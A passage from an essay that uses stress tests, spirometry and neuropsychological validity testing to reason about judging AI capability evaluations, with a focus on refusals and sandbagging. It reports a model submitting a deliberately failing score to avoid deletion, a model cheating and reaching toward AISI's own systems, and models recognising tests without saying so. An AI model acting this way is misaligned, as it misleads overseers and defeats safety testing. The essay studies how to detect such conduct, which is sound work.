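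About 40% of laboratories nevertheless treat reaching the target heart rate as the main reason to end the test. In another study that Almaadawy and colleagues review, patients continued for an average of 3.5 minutes after reaching the target, and the ECG change that suggests a poor blood supply to the heart roughly doubled. Almaadawy and colleagues recommend aiming for the patient's peak effort, whatever the heart rate. An AI tester who stops at a fixed token limit while the model is still improving makes a similar mistake.

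Missing the target can also be a symptom. In one study, patients who missed it had an 84% higher risk of death than those who reached it. But an inconclusive result doesn't always justify more tests. In *Downstream Imaging Studies Do Not Significantly Improve Outcome in Most Patients*, most people with chest pain who missed their target during a stress test with ultrasound gained little from further scans.

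### Spirometry

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out, and how much of it comes out in the first second. Poor effort makes healthy lungs look diseased, so the error runs in the opposite direction from the stress test. The American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society published detailed rules in 2019 for deciding which blows to trust. The main ones for adults are:

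| Rule | Problem it detects |
|---|---|
| No more than 0.1 litres or 5% of the total, whichever is larger, escapes before the blast | A hesitant start |
| No cough in the first second | A distorted one-second reading |
| At most 0.025 litres comes out in the last second, or the blow lasts 15 seconds, or the total matches or beats the patient's best so far | Stopping too soon |
| The next full breath in exceeds the breath blown out by no more than 0.1 litres or 5%, whichever is larger | Starting with the lungs partly empty |
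| The patient produces at least three acceptable blows, and the best two agree within 0.15 litres | Uneven effort |

If the best two blows differ too much, the patient tries again, usually up to eight blows in total. Staff report the largest values, not the average, because a patient can easily blow out less air than their lungs allow but can't blow out more.

The rules also require staff to pump three litres of air through the machine every day and check that it reads within 3% of that volume. During the test, staff must urge the patient on loudly, because a patient who looks comfortable has probably not filled their lungs.

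Few spirometry tests in ordinary practice meet the full standard. *Quality of spirometry and related diagnosis in primary care* found that only 20 of 149 did. Most met the rule on agreement between blows, but many failed the rules on a good start and maximal effort. Patients can evidently repeat the same inadequate effort, so consistent results don't prove that they tried hard.

Doctors keep some spirometry results that fall short of the full standard. If a patient stops blowing early, the measurement of air exhaled in the first second can still be sound. Graders mark each set of blows from A to F, and *Feasibility and Measurement Quality of Home‐Based Smartphone Spirometry in Children* counts grades A to C as clinically usable.

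### What would show that a model was tested properly

A low score on an AI capability test should clear the model only if the test also shows that both the model and the testers made an adequate effort. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. A high score counts regardless of effort, just as an abnormal ECG during an exercise test counts even if the patient stopped early.

Sending every inconclusive case to experts would be expensive. The hypothetical company described earlier clears 30 models a year on automated tests, which saves it $60 million. If 44% of those results were inconclusive, as in CE-MARC, experts would have to assess 13 more models, at a cost of $26 million. A developer should first repeat the test with a better set-up, which costs far less, and call in experts only if the result is still inconclusive.

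Four signs could together show adequate effort, although each fails in some cases. They are few refusals, working tools, scores that level off as effort rises, and success on tasks the model is known to be able to do.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, reliable measurement includes distinguishing refusals from inability. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 biology questions and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 30% if refusals count as wrong answers, 50% if testers leave them out, and 70% if it could have correctly answered every question it refused. If testers clear models that score below 45%, they would clear this one only by counting refusals as wrong. A model that never refuses but gives vague, useless answers to dangerous questions is harder to catch. Its refusal rate is zero, so testers have to read a sample of the answers as well as count refusals.

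AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. It was clearly making an effort, but its failure to solve the task properly wasn't evidence about its ability. Testers can catch such faults by running a known solution through the same set-up, much as clinic staff check a spirometer by pumping three litres of air through it. The known solution has to use the model's own tools, because a person at an ordinary keyboard might succeed even when the model's connection is broken.

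In spirometry, airflow can stop because the lungs are empty or because the patient's throat has closed. The graph can look flat in both cases, but the rules reject a blow cut short by a closed throat as a measure of total volume. An AI model's score can also level off because of the test set-up, as when models on FrontierMath kept repeating the same answer. A model that was holding back would also level off. Levelling off is therefore good evidence of a model's limit only if it happens with several different set-ups.

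Testers can include tasks that a weaker model in the same family has already solved. If the new model fails them, something is probably wrong with the test, unless the new model really does know less. If the developer removed virology papers from its training data, for example, it may fail virology tasks that its predecessor solved. Success on known tasks can also mislead if the tasks are harmless and the model holds back only on dangerous ones, so the known tasks should resemble the dangerous ones as closely as safety allows.

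If developers required all four signs, they would have to call many sound tests inconclusive. If each sign were missing from 10% of sound tests, independently of the others, 34% of sound tests would lack at least one. Developers could instead grade their tests, as spirometry staff do, and accept a lower grade for a small model far behind the frontier than for a flagship model.

### Patients with a reason to do badly

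Neuropsychologists test memory, attention and other mental abilities, often after a head injury. Some patients are seeking compensation or disability benefits and may gain from a low score. Others lose interest or don't try, for reasons unrelated to money.

A performance validity test is a task that people with real impairments can usually do, so a very low score suggests poor effort. In one such test, patients pick out words they have seen before, but the task requires very little memory. Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (*American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment*) support checking validity in everyone tested, including patients with no court case.

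Neuropsychologists usually choose a cutoff with at least 90% specificity. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023) explain in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* that this limits the number of honest patients whose results are labeled invalid. Someone with a brain injury can lose treatment or benefits because of such a label. The strict cutoff also lowers sensitivity, which averages 69% for well-studied tests.

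*Performance validity in outpatients with multiple sclerosis and cognitive complaints* gives figures for the word-recognition test at two cutoffs. The next table applies them to 1,000 hypothetical patients, 100 of whom are not making a proper effort.

| Score that counts as invalid | Sensitivity | Specificity | Honest patients flagged | Invalid performances missed | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
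| 84 or below | 84% | 90% | 90 | 16 | 48% |
| 82 or below | 67% | 95% | 45 | 33 | 60% |

The stricter cutoff, which that study used, halves the number of honest patients wrongly flagged but doubles the number of invalid performances missed. About two in five of the flags it produces are still wrong.

Neuropsychologists use several validity tests. If each test has 69% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10% of patients perform invalidly, then 43% of patients who fail one test are performing invalidly. This rises to 84% for patients who fail two tests if the tests' errors are independent, though tests of this kind may well share some errors.

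Roor and colleagues combined 47 studies with 6,484 patients and found that 16% failed a validity test. The rate was 10% in studies that excluded patients with something to gain. They treat these failure rates as the share of patients who performed invalidly, which overstates that share. A test with 90% specificity fails 10% of honest patients, so a 10% failure rate could occur even if everyone was trying. On the same assumptions, a 16% failure rate implies that about 10% of patients performed invalidly. Of the patients who failed, 43% would then have performed invalidly, instead of the 57% that Roor and colleagues calculate.

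AI developers should usually choose the more sensitive cutoff, because a false alarm from a validity check means only that they have to repeat the test or get an expert assessment. Neuropsychologists have to worry much more about false alarms, because patients bear the consequences.

### Models that do worse than they can

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

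*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a case that comes closer to spontaneous sandbagging. A model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The case shows that a model can underperform without being told to, but because this model faced a threat of deletion, it doesn't show how often a model would do so in an ordinary capability test.

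IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's testing, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model's silence about being tested is therefore almost no evidence that it thinks the situation is real. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* relayed a similar warning from OpenAI about its newer models.

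A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. People who know they are taking an exam usually try harder. A model that suspects it is in an alignment test, which examines what it chooses to do, may behave better than it would in real use. In a capability test, which examines what the model can do, the worry is that it may perform worse than it can.

Evidence about behavioural tests can't simply stand in for evidence about capability tests. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, quotes a finding that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. This doesn't mean that 29% of the model's capability results were too low. Anthropic checked separately for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests.

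Models can also refuse tasks in both kinds of test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to engage. Refusals in that test may reveal something about the model's choices, whereas a refusal on a capability test leaves the tester without a measurement.

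OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists sandbagging as a research category, a subject that needs more study before the company can track it as closely as biology or hacking. Under the framework, OpenAI can respond to sandbagging either by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging.

The first response is to use a method that relies less on the model's cooperation, much as a doctor gives dipyridamole to a patient who can't exercise enough. It is the better option when it works, because it produces an actual measurement. But the developer still has to show that the new method drew out the model's full capability.

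An upper bound on the model's score is easy to calculate when it openly refuses questions. In the example with 100 biology questions, the bound is 70%, because the model could at most have answered all 40 refused questions correctly. Deliberate wrong answers are harder to account for. The model might have known the right answer to any question it got wrong, so the strict upper bound is 100%. A developer could set the upper bound below 100% based on similar models, but would have to judge how similar they are. The simplest safe course is to treat the model as though it had reached the cutoff and send it to experts or add safeguards.

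Both responses also require the developer to notice or suspect the sandbagging. If a model underperforms convincingly enough to pass every check, the developer will treat its low score as genuine.

### Too few known cases

The medical comparison is weakest here. To measure how well a validity test works, researchers need some people known to be holding back and others known to be trying. They usually find these people in one of two ways.

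One way to study faking is to ask healthy volunteers to pretend to be impaired. *Proposal for a new tool assessing validity performance in forensic neuropsychological testing* describes a study in which researchers told one group to fake a mental deficit and another to do its best. In *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery*, the most promising tests detected about 60% of the volunteers who faked, at a specificity of at least 90%.

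The other method is to compare patients whom independent evidence has already classified as faking or honest. The two methods can give very different results. In *Detection of malingering*, a Chinese version of an interview for detecting faked mental illness had a sensitivity of 20% with volunteers and 85% with the classified patients. *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* calls research to validate such tools "inherently problematic" and cites advice to use both methods and compare them.

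AI researchers can do the first kind of study by instructing or training a model to underperform and seeing whether a check detects it. AISI has evaluated ten detection methods in roughly this way. Researchers have an advantage over psychologists here, because they can compare the same model with and without the instruction as many times as they like.

Researchers can't yet properly test checks for underperformance on genuine examples, because there are hardly any confirmed cases of models underperforming on their own in real capability tests. If they had ten and a check detected all of them, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%. To measure specificity, they also need models that are certainly doing their best, but there is no agreed reference standard for confirming that.

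A check that works on one group may fail on another. Roor and colleagues excluded patients with dementia from their review because too many of them fail validity tests despite trying. They describe a study of 21 older people in Portugal with mild cognitive impairment, in which 67% failed although none had anything obvious to gain by failing. Most had less than six years of schooling, and Roor and colleagues think many of these failures were false alarms. *Examining the Clinical Utility of Selected Memory-Based Embedded Performance Validity Tests* found that, in people with multiple sclerosis, several checks built into ordinary memory tests could barely separate valid from invalid performances. AI developers have at least as much reason to doubt a check calibrated on last year's models.

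Even rare sandbagging could matter for a flagship model. In the earlier example, clearing a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous required a test that missed no more than 0.25% of dangerous models. Suppose one dangerous model in 100 sandbags, the test catches all the others, and a validity check detects sandbagging with the 69% sensitivity typical of neuropsychology. The test and check together would still miss 0.31% of dangerous models, or 0.8% if the check's sensitivity were 20%, as in the Chinese study of volunteers.
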